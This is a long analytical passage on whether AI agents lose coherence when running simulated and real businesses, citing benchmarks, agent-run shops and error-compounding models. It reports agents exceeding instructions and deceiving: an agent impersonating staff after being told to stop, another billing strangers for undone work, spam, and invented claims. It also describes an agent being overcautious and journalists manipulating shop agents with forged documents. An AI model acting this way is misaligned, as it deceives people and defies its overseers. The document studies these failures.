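*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao et al., 2026) is a harder test in which the agent runs an online shop. The agent starts with 2,000 yuan in cash and a 1,000-yuan deposit, and can list up to 50 products at a time from a catalogue of 98,843. The products and their daily demand come from a year of real records from 1688, a Chinese wholesale marketplace. The agent holds no stock. When a customer places an order, the shop pays the supplier at once but receives the customer's money only after delivery, and a refund or bad review may follow days later. The agent can act every twelve simulated hours for 365 days.

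The study tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, in two harnesses. ReAct is a minimal loop around the shop's tools, and Hermes adds memory, planning and the ability to run code. Each combination of model and harness had three runs. Three people with no experience of online selling also ran the shop for a simulated year, spread over five real days.

The people finished with an average of 217,610 yuan. The best combination, Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes, averaged 59,460 yuan, or 27.3% of the human average. A simple program that dropped unsold products and replaced them from the daily market report made 24,480 yuan, outperforming 6 of the 16 combinations.

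Shi and colleagues suggest that two kinds of failure contributed to the gap. An agent loses operational coherence when it gradually stops tending the shop or following up on its earlier decisions. It loses strategic coherence when it stays busy but drifts from the goal of making money, or keeps to a policy that the evidence has shown to be bad. They also think a decline in activity often begins with strategic drift.

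Activity is the share of decision points at which an agent used at least one of the shop's tools, calculated for every 30-day stretch of a run. The agent's score is the lowest of these shares. An agent that used a tool at every decision point for eleven months and then used none for 30 days would score zero. The people scored 100%. The models' scores ranged from 10.6% for Kimi K2.6 to 99.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, both in ReAct.

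Some individual runs show a clear loss of coherence. On day 104 of one run, Kimi K2.6 decided that the shop could not recover. It still had useful actions available, but it took no action at 355 of its remaining 523 decision points. In another run, Qwen3.7-Max misremembered the length of the year. On day 282 it thought the run would end on day 285, so it stopped filling empty places in the shop with 83 days left. It noticed the mistake only after day 285.

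Other examples are closer to bad judgement. Claude Opus 4.8 cut its range from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322 because it assumed that removing weak products would send more customers to the rest, which was false in this simulation. Shi and colleagues count this as a strategic failure because the agent never revised the policy. But it was following one plan towards one goal, much like the agent whose lemonade stand went bankrupt. If this were called a loss of coherence, the term would apply to any persistent mistake.

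GPT-5.6 Sol's results in ReAct suggest that much of the gap between models and people comes from strategy rather than loss of coherence. The model was almost never idle, made 7,257 tool calls to the people's 8,311, and got very similar results in all three runs, yet it finished with only 19% of the human average. The people did better through volume. They handled 9,442 orders on average, nearly three times as many as the busiest combination, at a lower profit margin than 14 of the 16 combinations. They also moved into more expensive products as their cash grew, while GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.6 kept listing products at much the same prices.

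### CEO-Bench and the effect of a shorter run

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) is a longer and more complicated test. The agent runs a fictional software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It has 34 tools for pricing, advertising, research, customer support and negotiation with large clients. It can query the company's records but has to infer what customers want from who subscribes, who cancels and what people post on social media. The run ends if the company runs out of money.

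The study gave each of 16 models three attempts. Only three models finished any attempt with more than the $1 million they started with. In their best runs, Claude Fable 5 ended with $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million. A fixed set of rules that used no language model made $15.8 million. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the researchers chose those rules by trying many versions in the simulation, whereas each agent had to learn the market as it went. No human played, so the results can't show how an ordinary manager would have done.

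Survival alone is a poor measure of coherence. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in both of its other attempts, while Qwen 3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 survived all 500 days every time without ever making a profit. Claude Opus 4.7 narrowed its options early in its best run, repeatedly choosing to spend less, wait and protect its cash.

In the most useful experiment for premise 2, Chen and colleagues shortened the run to 50 days and told the agents about the change. None of the models tested finished above its starting balance, although they should have done much better if long duration were the main problem. The researchers conclude that most models are still weak at coordinating decisions even towards a short-term goal. A new company may need more than 50 days to earn back what it spends on winning customers, so a loss at that point is not necessarily a mistake. Still,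 the result makes it harder to blame the losses in the full test on a decline in performance over a long run.

The CEO-Bench study also raises a doubt about Vending-Bench, where a language model plays the suppliers and may reward an agent for promises that no real wholesaler would believe. CEO-Bench uses fixed rules for almost everything, so an agent can't talk a customer into paying more than that customer's hidden limit. Some of the rise in Vending-Bench 2 scores could therefore come from models getting better at persuading other models.

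### YC-Bench and rules that agents write and ignore

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain et al., 2026) is designed to test memory more directly. The agent runs a start-up for a year with $200,000 and eight employees, and chooses which contracts to accept. About a third of the clients are dishonest. After the agent accepts a job from one of them, the work grows until the deadline is almost impossible to meet. The agent sees only its last 20 turns and a notepad that the harness shows it every turn. If it doesn't write down which clients to avoid, it soon has no record of them in view.

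Twelve models were tested with three runs each. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, finishing with an average of $1.27 million. GLM-5 finished with $1.21 million at about a tenth of the running cost. Seven models finished with less money than they started with, on average. The study compares the models with a simple program that always takes the best-paid job and assigns everyone to it, but not with humans. How much an agent used its notepad was the strongest predictor of success. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent kept no written list of clients to avoid.

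Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model that ran Andon Market, showed the clearest loss of coherence. On turn 7 of one run, it wrote itself a rule to take one task at a time and a correct formula for checking whether a job was feasible. On turn 8 it accepted four tasks without inspecting any of them, and over the whole run it averaged about seven at once. It could still see the rule, because its notepad was in front of it every turn. The test's instructions told agents to run several tasks at once where possible, which may explain why it broke its own rule. But they don't explain why it failed to use the formula, or why its notes still showed $152,000 when the company was $3,000 in debt.

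He et al. describe coherence as a series of steps in which the agent has to notice something, record it, retrieve it and act on it, and they find that models fail at different steps. Gemini 3 Flash hardly ever recorded anything. It repeated the same four commands every turn and failed all 12 jobs it accepted from dishonest clients, yet it never went bankrupt and averaged $394,000. Grok 4.20 noted that it had a month's money left and then took a job from a client whose previous jobs had all failed. Even Opus 4.6 once accepted work from a client it had blacklisted.

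The researchers also varied how many turns the agents could see. Three of the four models did best with 30 turns and one with 20, and all four did worse when they could see more. This fits the earlier finding that a larger memory did not help GPT-4o mini. In these tests, agents often fail because they don't use the information they can see.

### What a low balance can show

An agent's total earnings in a simulated business don't show whether it lost coherence. Suppose two agents run identical vending machines for a year. One makes $20 a day for 360 days because it never learns to bargain. The other makes $40 a day for 180 days, then stops selling because it comes to believe, without evidence, that the machine is unsafe. Both make $7,200, but only the second has lost coherence. A third agent might bargain well and work steadily but make the same amount because its best supplier closed in March.

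The day an agent's sales stop is a better measure of how long it can keep a business running than its final balance. Sonnet's sales stopped after 102 days on average, and Haiku's after 8. But stopping can also be sensible when a run has a known end. In its best run of CEO-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers left by day 420 and still finished with $11.3 million. The run ended on day 500 and only the final cash counted, so it had no reason to spend money on customers who would pay later.

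Activity over time can reveal a decline before sales stop. In MerchantBench, the share of decision points at which Qwen3.7-Max did something useful in ReAct fell from 68% in the first quarter to 23% in the last. But activity is a poor guide to success. The simple program scored 100% for activity and made less than half as much as Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes, where the model scored 22.2%. A drop in activity is suspicious mainly when the agent's notes show that it has given up or forgotten something, as Kimi K2.6's notes did on day 104.

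Variation between runs reveals more about an agent's own behaviour when the researchers control for luck. CEO-Bench used the same random seed, the number from which a simulation generates its chance events, for all three of a model's runs. Different parts of the market also drew on separate streams of random numbers, so an agent's choices in one area didn't change its luck in another. Bad luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for GPT-5.6 Sol making $11.3 million once and going bankrupt twice. It may have lost coherence in the failed runs, or it may have followed a risky plan each time, such as betting everything on one product, which would make its results vary even if it stayed coherent.

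An agent can fail in the same way every time, so low variation doesn't prove coherence. Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt in all three of its CEO-Bench runs, after an average of 137 days with a standard deviation of only 10. Steady activity, similar results and little money, as with GPT-5.6 Sol in MerchantBench, point to poor strategy. Falling activity and very different results from the same starting point suggest lost coherence, but a researcher has to read the agent's notes and messages to confirm it.

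By these standards, premise 2 was plainly true of the models of early 2025 and still true of several models tested in 2026. The evidence for it is much weaker for the top models on Vending-Bench 2, which work steadily all year and fall short mainly in how much they earn. None of the other three studies included GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Carbon.

There are too few runs to rule out occasional breakdowns in these models. Suppose a model breaks down in one run out of ten, perhaps because every step carries a small, constant chance of a ruinous mistake. The chance that five runs all go smoothly is then 0.9^5, or 59%. A researcher would need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one breakdown. Andon Labs reports that a simulated year with GPT-6 Astra costs $810, so 29 runs would cost about $23,500.

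## What happens when models run real businesses and open-ended projects

Real businesses test premise 2 under harsher conditions than simulations do, because customers can lie to the agent and there may be no demand for what it sells. The evidence is also messier, because each venture runs only once and people step in when something goes badly wrong.

A venture run by an agent can fail for four main reasons: the agent loses coherence, it judges badly while keeping to its goal and plan, it is too pliable and lets customers talk it into things that hurt the business, or too few people want the product, which can also ruin a business run by a human. Only lost coherence directly supports premise 2. Pliability is harder to classify, because granting one foolish discount is just a bad decision, but an agent that customers persuade to stop seeking a profit has drifted from its assigned goal, even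 though the pressure came from outside.

### Project Vend's first month

In spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, named Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack. It could search the web, and it kept notes because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window. People from Andon Labs restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. They also played the wholesaler, without telling Claudius.

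Claudius did some of the job well. It quickly found two suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk, began taking pre-orders when an employee suggested it, and refused to sell harmful goods. But it also made several mistakes, and the shop lost money. The largest loss came when Claudius bought many metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid.

| What Claudius did | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Ignored an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online | Weak judgement |
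| Quoted prices for metal cubes without finding out what they cost | Weak judgement |
| Raised a price in response to high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 | Weak judgement |
| Gave away a bag of chips and a tungsten cube, and handed out discount codes | Pliability |
| Told customers to pay into an account it had invented | Unclear |
| Announced the end of discount codes and offered them again within days | Lost coherence or pliability |

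The return of the discount codes is the most interesting of these for premise 2. An employee had pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and made a plan to drop the codes, but then offered them again. It may have forgotten its plan, or it may have given in again because customers kept asking for discounts.

On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. When an employee there told it that no such person existed, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it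 tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

Claudius then noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes described a meeting that never took place, in which the security team told it that someone had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was a person. After passing on this explanation, it went back to running the shop.

This was a clear loss of coherence, and no customer had asked Claudius to behave this way. It resembles the Vending-Bench run in which a model of the same period reported a cyber crime to the FBI, except that Claudius recovered, partly by making up a second story. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode. It mentions that parts of the set-up were deceptive, since Claudius was using Slack when its instructions said email, but discovering this would not normally lead a person to form false beliefs about themselves.

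### What changed in the second phase

A later report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), describes a business that performed much better. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4, and later on Sonnet 4.5. It had software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, a reminder tool, and an inventory list that always showed what each item had cost. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and Claudius expanded to New York and London.

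One of Anthropic's most effective changes was a simple instruction that Claudius research the price and delivery time of a new product before replying to a customer. Its quotes became higher and its delivery estimates longer, but both were more realistic. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the newer models, because the tools and instructions also changed and customers had begun to tire of haggling.

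Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, an agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash tripled the number of refunds, doubled the number of store credits, and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same underlying model, so their shared leniency is not surprising. Some nights they got stuck in a loop, congratulating each other for hours in messages that eventually turned to "eternal transcendence", which did nothing for the shop. Anthropic eventually stopped this with firmer instructions.

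Other mistakes in the second phase were mostly poor judgement or credulity. Both agents were ready to agree now on a price for onions they would buy in January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire them as a guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. It also accepted an unsupported claim about how a whole department had voted, and announced that an employee called Mihir had become chief executive.

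Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) covers a wider group of seven vending machines run by AI agents, mostly in the offices of AI companies. By August 2025 the machines had made more than $14,000 in sales to over 500 users, but none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from Andon Labs. One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, offered $50 of store credit for $1. A customer asked for $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and the agent let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit he was buying. It also agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. By its own estimate, it had promised goods costing $493,345 in return for $40.

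Andon Labs found that reminding an agent of its profit goal often got it to pursue that goal again. This suggests that the agents could still follow the goal but gave it too little weight when a friendly customer wanted something else. Under the definition of drift used here, an agent that needs regular reminders of its goal has still drifted.

Another problem in the same report fits premise 2 more closely. The agents' language tended to become more grandiose over time, especially when they wrote to one another. After Andon Labs' staff left some refund requests unanswered for half an hour, one agent filled its reasoning with talk of a nuclear payment apocalypse and created many useless notes and tasks. It had exaggerated a small business setback by reading and adding to its own messages. In extreme cases, agents in this state stopped using their tools efficiently.

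### Journalists against a vending machine

In November 2025 Anthropic lent Claudius to the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom for three weeks. Joanna Stern, who looked after the machine, described the trial in an article that To Vima republished. The first version ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and kept to its rules while only a few people could talk to it, before nearly 70 journalists joined the Slack channel.

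One reporter spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a day of free goods. A colleague then cited an invented company rule and told Claudius to stop charging, so it set every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. By then it had lost more than $1,000.

The second version used Sonnet 4.5 and had Seymour Cash as its boss. For a while it refused price cuts and special requests. The first reporter returned with forged papers describing the business as a public-benefit company devoted partly to fun, and forged board minutes suspending Cash's authority and all sales for profit. Claudius passed these on to Cash, who accepted them after some discussion, and everything was free again.

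Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that a full context window might have made Claudius lose track of its goals and priorities. That is plausible for the first collapse, which took hours of conversation. It is less convincing for the second, where the agents followed what they took to be an order from the board without checking whether it was real. The shop was also unusual in having 70 professional investigators as customers. The trial is good evidence that these models were easy to deceive, but weaker evidence that they could not stay with a goal when left alone.

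### Luna and the missing handbook

Andon Market, the San Francisco shop run by Luna, is a longer test with ordinary customers. It opened in April 2026. By September it had $60,000 left of its original $100,000, according to an SFGate account of a visit quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), and it was taking in far less than the AI cost to run.

Luna's handling of the late employee is the clearest example of lost coherence. According to TechFeed's Japanese summary of a report in The Decoder, Luna wrote a rule six days before hiring anyone that three unexplained late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal warning, and continued lateness to dismissal. The employee arrived late 17 times, once opening the shop 68 minutes late, but Luna formally recorded only six of these late arrivals.

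The Next Web reports that Luna responded to the problem for months by issuing warnings and arranging extra training. But it had lost track of the rule about what should follow. After Andon Labs prompted it to find the rule, Luna recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out the decision. The company admitted, in a statement quoted by Pirate Wires, that Luna "needed a nudge".

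Some of the delay may have come from leniency. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thought a human boss would probably have dismissed the employee much sooner. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, adds that the employee once bought snacks with the company card after Luna had withdrawn permission. Luna later recommended a replacement who had missed their first interview appointment. This was weak judgement that a perfect memory of the handbook would not have prevented.

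Luna's smaller lapses are also mixed evidence of lost coherence. It repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to remove it. If anyone explained the mistake, Luna did not retain the explanation. In a phone interview with NBC, it explained why the shop stocked a particular brand of tea, although the shop sold no tea. Luna noticed this error without help and, according to Moneywise, emailed a correction within minutes.

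Lack of demand probably explains much of the shop's loss. The SFGate reporter found it empty on a sunny weekday afternoon, with shelves of games, paperbacks and expensive soap dispensers. When IEEE Spectrum spoke to a clerk about an hour into a shift, two people had come in and neither had bought anything. Luna chose the stock, so it is partly responsible, but an agent can act coherently and still stock things few people want. The same clerk called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off, but also said it was almost as if he ran the shop and the AI had a checklist.

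News reports also differ on which model was responsible. The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6, while TechFeed names Claude Opus 4.8. Andon Labs may have changed the model during the year, or one of the reports may be wrong.

### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm opened in mid-April 2026 under Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini. The first two weeks went fairly well. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports sales of 44,000 Swedish kronor, or about $4,659. Mona had hired two baristas and handled the necessary registrations and approvals. It sold 300 coffees for $952 to a customer who wanted to give them away, and charged a startup $317 to name a pastry after it for three months.

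The longer-run figures are worse. Futurism, citing the Associated Press, puts sales at $5,700 and spending at more than $16,000 out of a budget of $21,000. The gap is not a measure of the café's monthly losses, because new cafés have large opening costs. Mona's first task list included a $13,000 deposit, which would account for most of the spending if it came out of the same budget.

Mona's ordering shows both poor judgement and lost coherence. It bought 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the staff pointed this out, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes another example from Andon Labs' account. Fresh tomatoes were spoiling too quickly, so Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. In both cases it pursued a sensible goal with little understanding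 of food.

The timing of Mona's orders is better evidence for premise 2, because Mona could place orders but did not connect each one with those before it. It missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and had to place expensive emergency orders, one of which arrived at 5 a.m. and brought a barista in on his day off. It also placed ten separate orders with one supplier in 48 hours, which wasted $106 in delivery fees. A competent manager who had missed the deadline twice would set a reminder, and one who had already ordered cups that morning would add the lids to the same order.

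Mona also wrote to the alcohol licensing authority under the name of an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that officials would answer a human faster. PYMNTS reports that after someone told it to stop, it did the same thing under a different colleague's name. Mona may have forgotten the instruction, or it may have thought the instruction applied only to that employee's name. We would need a record of its reasoning to know which.

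### Three-day businesses

*Make Me a Million-Bench*, which Andon Labs published on 5 December 2026, gave newer models a more open-ended task. Three models each invented and started five businesses, with $1,000 for each. They had bank accounts, web hosting, email and a way to take payments, and could create helper agents. They could not send unsolicited messages, had to deliver within 24 hours, and had to offer something customers could not get by asking a chatbot. All 15 businesses lost money over 77 hours.

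| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

The individual losses come from Andon Labs, while the revenue figures and the descriptions of the models' behaviour come from *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). Astra came first because it spent so little, with only about $65 of advertising per business. It applied the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. Fable sold energy-code reports to builders and same-day funeral programmes to families, but spent heavily on advertising. Neon promised customers things it did not yet have, and twice entered a made-up date of birth in a sign-up form.

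Very little of this looks like lost coherence. Astra was consistently too cautious, and a model that did nothing would have beaten it. Fable struggled to turn visitors into customers. Every sale came through Google Ads, and 1.7% of people who clicked on its ads bought something, compared with about 4% for typical human-run businesses. At the human rate, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640. If costs had stayed the same, Fable's five businesses would have lost a total of about $69 instead of $1,013.

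Results from Vending-Bench 2, where the earlier GPT-6 Astra averaged more than $15,000, also suggest that weak demand contributed to the losses. The benchmark simulates customers who already want drinks from the machine, but anyone launching a new website has to find customers. Three days is a short time to do that, and too short to reveal the kind of forgetting that kept Luna from enforcing its attendance policy. The published losses exclude the cost of running the models, so the true losses were larger.

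A rougher trial produced more signs of lost coherence. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes seven agents that each received $300, an unlocked computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had no revenue. Almost every agent chose to sleep for most of the time, and one, Muse, slept for more than 40 hours straight. The long sleeps are hard to reconcile with the goal, because a business with no customers has little to wait for.

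The active agents in that trial were not much better. Email providers blocked Qwen 3.8 for sending too many messages, so it billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses and sent them spam. These were serious failures of judgement and honesty, but the agents were still trying to make money.

In an earlier trial, the same organiser gave GPT-5.6 Sol a working phone app for 24 hours. Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* reports that the app went from 61 users to 66 and earned no new revenue. The agent made some useful changes to the code, then spent most of the day repeatedly looking for a way to reach customers. This resembles looping in some ways, but a human founder with an unknown app and one day to promote it might have spent the time similarly.

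### Open-ended goals in the AI Village

In the AI Village, which the non-profit Sage launched in April 2025, agents work on open-ended goals for days or weeks. The agents come from several companies, and each has a computer and shares a group chat with the others while the public watches online. The first group had to choose a charity and raise money for it, and collected about $2,000 in a month. One member, GPT-4o, kept pausing itself for no clear reason, and Sage replaced it.

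Later goals produced more complicated failures. The agents organised a story reading in a San Francisco park that about two dozen people attended, but they had spent time on a contact list that did not exist. In another project, they recruited 39 people for a psychology experiment but left out the experimental condition, so there was nothing to compare. They had done many of the tasks an experiment requires, including writing the questions and finding participants, but lost track of why they were doing them. A business's accounts would not show this kind of lost coherence.

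Sage's review of 2025 described clear progress between generations of models. The early agents often made things up and became distracted within minutes or hours. Those at the end of the year were more truthful and stayed on task for longer, although they tended to become less effective after finishing the obvious steps. The review is useful evidence because Sage watched many models in a similar setting, but the goals and the mix of agents kept changing, so we can't estimate a precise rate of improvement from it.

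### Publicity, human help and single runs

The organisers of these ventures have reasons to publicise them. Andon Labs makes its money mainly by testing models for AI companies before release, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. In September 2026 it also began offering Pion, its platform for businesses run by agents, to outside users. Amusing failures bring it attention, and signs that agents can almost manage a company help it sell Pion. Barmann calls Andon Market a stunt and a marketing tool. Anthropic sells the model that ran Project Vend.

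This affects which failures people hear about, though it doesn't make the reported ones false. Newspapers around the world covered Mona's 120 eggs, but they would not have covered a punctual order of milk. The anecdotes therefore show that certain failures happen, but not how often. A lapse that Luna made once in 10,000 decisions would mean something very different from the same lapse made once in 50.

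Human involvement affects the evidence in both directions. Customers who try to trick an agent cause failures it might not have had alone, while staff prevent others. In Andon Labs' vending business, a person had to approve every purchase, and a reviewer stopped one agent from emailing MIT to license algorithms for a customer who pretended to have $1 million. Even in Make Me a Million-Bench, which was supposed to allow no human help, Astra filed 21 requests for it, and Faisal writes that Neon completed tasks that Astra and Fable sent to a person.

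Staff can also hide an agent's breakdown. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs the workers at Andon Market and guarantees their pay. If Luna decided that the shop had closed for good, someone would still open it the next morning and tell Andon Labs that something was wrong. The agents running shops in 2026 have not broken down as those running simulated vending machines did in early 2025, but this is weak evidence that they could have kept going alone.

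There is also no human shopkeeper to compare the models with. Many new shops run by people lose money in their first six months. A proper comparison would need a second shop with the same rent, budget and staff but a human manager, and preferably several shops of each kind.

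## How small errors add up over many steps

The shops and simulations show that some agents lose coherence, but they don't show that this was bound to happen. A stronger argument for premise 3, the claim that the fault lies in the systems, is that failure on long tasks follows from the way language models work. If a model has a small chance of going wrong at every step, it has a large chance of going wrong somewhere in a long task, however good its tools are.

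### LeCun's argument

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next. Researchers call such models autoregressive. Yann LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, declared that autoregressive language models "are doomed". LeCun, a computer scientist then at New York University and Meta, pictured all possible answers as a branching tree in which only some branches are correct. If every token has a probability $e$ of taking the model off the correct branches, the probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is

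$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

LeCun argued that the probability of a correct answer falls towards zero as the answer gets longer, and he thought the problem was "not fixable (without a major redesign)". According to The Decoder, he also focused his criticism on token-by-token prediction in a debate with Adam Brown, who was far more optimistic about language models.

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, whatever happened at the other steps, and one mistake ruins the task. It completes two steps with probability $p \times p$, and $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. Its half-life is the number of steps it can complete half the time. Solving $p^n = 0.5$ gives a half-life of $n = \ln 0.5 / \ln p$.

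| Success at each step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Half-life in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0% | 7 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

On a test of 100 separate steps, an agent that succeeds 99% of the time and one that succeeds 99.9% of the time would get nearly the same score, about 99 and 100. On a long task, though, the better agent would last ten times as long before failing. The formula could therefore explain why a model with excellent exam results does badly at a job.

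Compounding also gives a reason for optimism. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that a tiny improvement at each step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete. Raising success per step from 99% to 99.5% doubles the half-life to 138 steps, and raising it to 99.75% doubles it again.

LeCun's conclusion depends on treating errors as independent. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that LeCun called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. Fridman asked whether a model's training might pull its text back towards the truth after a mistake.

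It is also unclear what counts as an error. If $e$ is the chance of any slip, the formula is wrong, because a model can write a false line of algebra, notice it and still reach the right answer. The formula is much more plausible if $e$ is the chance of a slip from which the model never recovers, but then we can't estimate $e$ by counting slips. *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed*, a reply to LeCun, makes the related point that a long series of actions only has to make sense, not match one particular series. For example, an agent that buys shelving before hiring a van, instead of after, can still be acting correctly.

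### Ord's half-life

Most real tasks don't come divided into equal steps, so Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, used time instead in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). His data came from the research organisation METR, which had compared agents' success on 170 tasks, mainly in software and AI research, with the time people needed for them. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failing, which statisticians call a hazard, for each minute a person would need to do the task. An agent that finishes an hour-long task in five minutes therefore still faces an hour's worth of risk.

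If the hazard is constant, the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

where $T_{50}$ is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work therefore has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The model also predicts how much shorter a task must be if an employer wants more than a 50% chance of success. For a success rate $q$, we need the length $T_q$ at which $2^{-T_q/T_{50}} = q$. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

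$$\frac{T_q}{T_{50}} = \frac{\ln q}{\ln 0.5}$$

On Ord's model, an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon is 1/69 of it. METR had estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model in its data. That agent would therefore be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person 51 seconds or less.

The predicted 80% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 19 minutes, and METR's estimate was 15, a difference Ord considered within the margin of error. Ord also drew constant-hazard curves over the results of six agents. Overall, they fitted about as well as METR's curves, which have two adjustable parameters instead of one, although Ord had not yet run a formal statistical comparison.

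People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, their success rate at 12 hours would be 6%, but it was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at repairing earlier mistakes. The difference could also come from combining people of different abilities, because the weaker ones fail early and the results on long tasks then depend mostly on the stronger ones.

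### Whether the risk falls as a task goes on

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, abandoned the constant hazard. A new analysis of METR's data had used a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}$$

Here $s$ sets the time scale and $k$ describes how the hazard changes as the task goes on. The hazard is constant if $k$ is 1, falls if $k$ is below 1, and rises if $k$ is above 1. Every model had a $k$ below 1, most of them around 0.6, and people had a $k$ of about 0.37.

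These differences have large effects away from the 50% horizon, as a calculation from the formula shows.

| | Constant hazard, k = 1 | Typical model, k = 0.6 | People, k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at four times the 50% horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | 32% | 15% | 5% |
| 99% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | 1/69 | 1/1,160 | 1/93,000 |

A falling hazard makes very long tasks look more achievable and high reliability look harder. The last figure in the table can't be taken literally, because it would mean that people who complete 90-minute tasks half the time are 99% reliable only on tasks shorter than a tenth of a second. Ord warns that 99% horizons are very uncertain, because METR's usual curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long.

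A falling hazard would count against the objection, since an agent that got through the first hour of a task would be less likely to fail in the second. But Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves of this kind can't show that the hazard falls within a task, because different tasks may carry different risks.

Suppose an agent's risk of failure is constant within each task, with a half-life of one hour for half of all tasks and ten hours for the other half. The agent succeeds on 72% of one-hour tasks. If every task carried the same risk, its success rate at ten hours would be under 4%. The actual rate is 25%, almost all of it from the easier kind of task. Judging by the averages alone, someone would wrongly conclude that the agent becomes less likely to fail the longer it works.

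Zhao gets more information by comparing repeated runs of the same task. In this example, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed 56% of the time, and one run of a two-hour task succeeds just as often. The two rates are equal for any mixture of tasks with constant hazards, as long as the mixture is the same at every length. If the hazard rises within tasks, a two-hour run succeeds less often than two one-hour runs both succeed.

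Using this method on METR's records, Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling hazard in any model. In the older of two datasets, the hazard appeared to rise for the five strongest models. Results from the newer dataset were less consistent. A strict comparison, using only runs started at different times, was possible for five of its strongest models, and the hazard appeared to rise in three of them. When Zhao kept only tasks whose length came from timing real people, the evidence was inconclusive for all ten of the strongest models.

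Even the clearer results have two possible explanations. Agents may become more likely to fail as they go on, as they would if errors compounded. Or longer tasks may be harder for agents than the time humans take on them suggests. Zhao says that telling these apart would require testing the same task at several lengths. For now, METR's data don't establish whether the hazard rises, falls or stays constant, and Chen and colleagues list as an open question whether any general theory of reliability on long tasks is possible.

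### What happens when an agent corrects its errors

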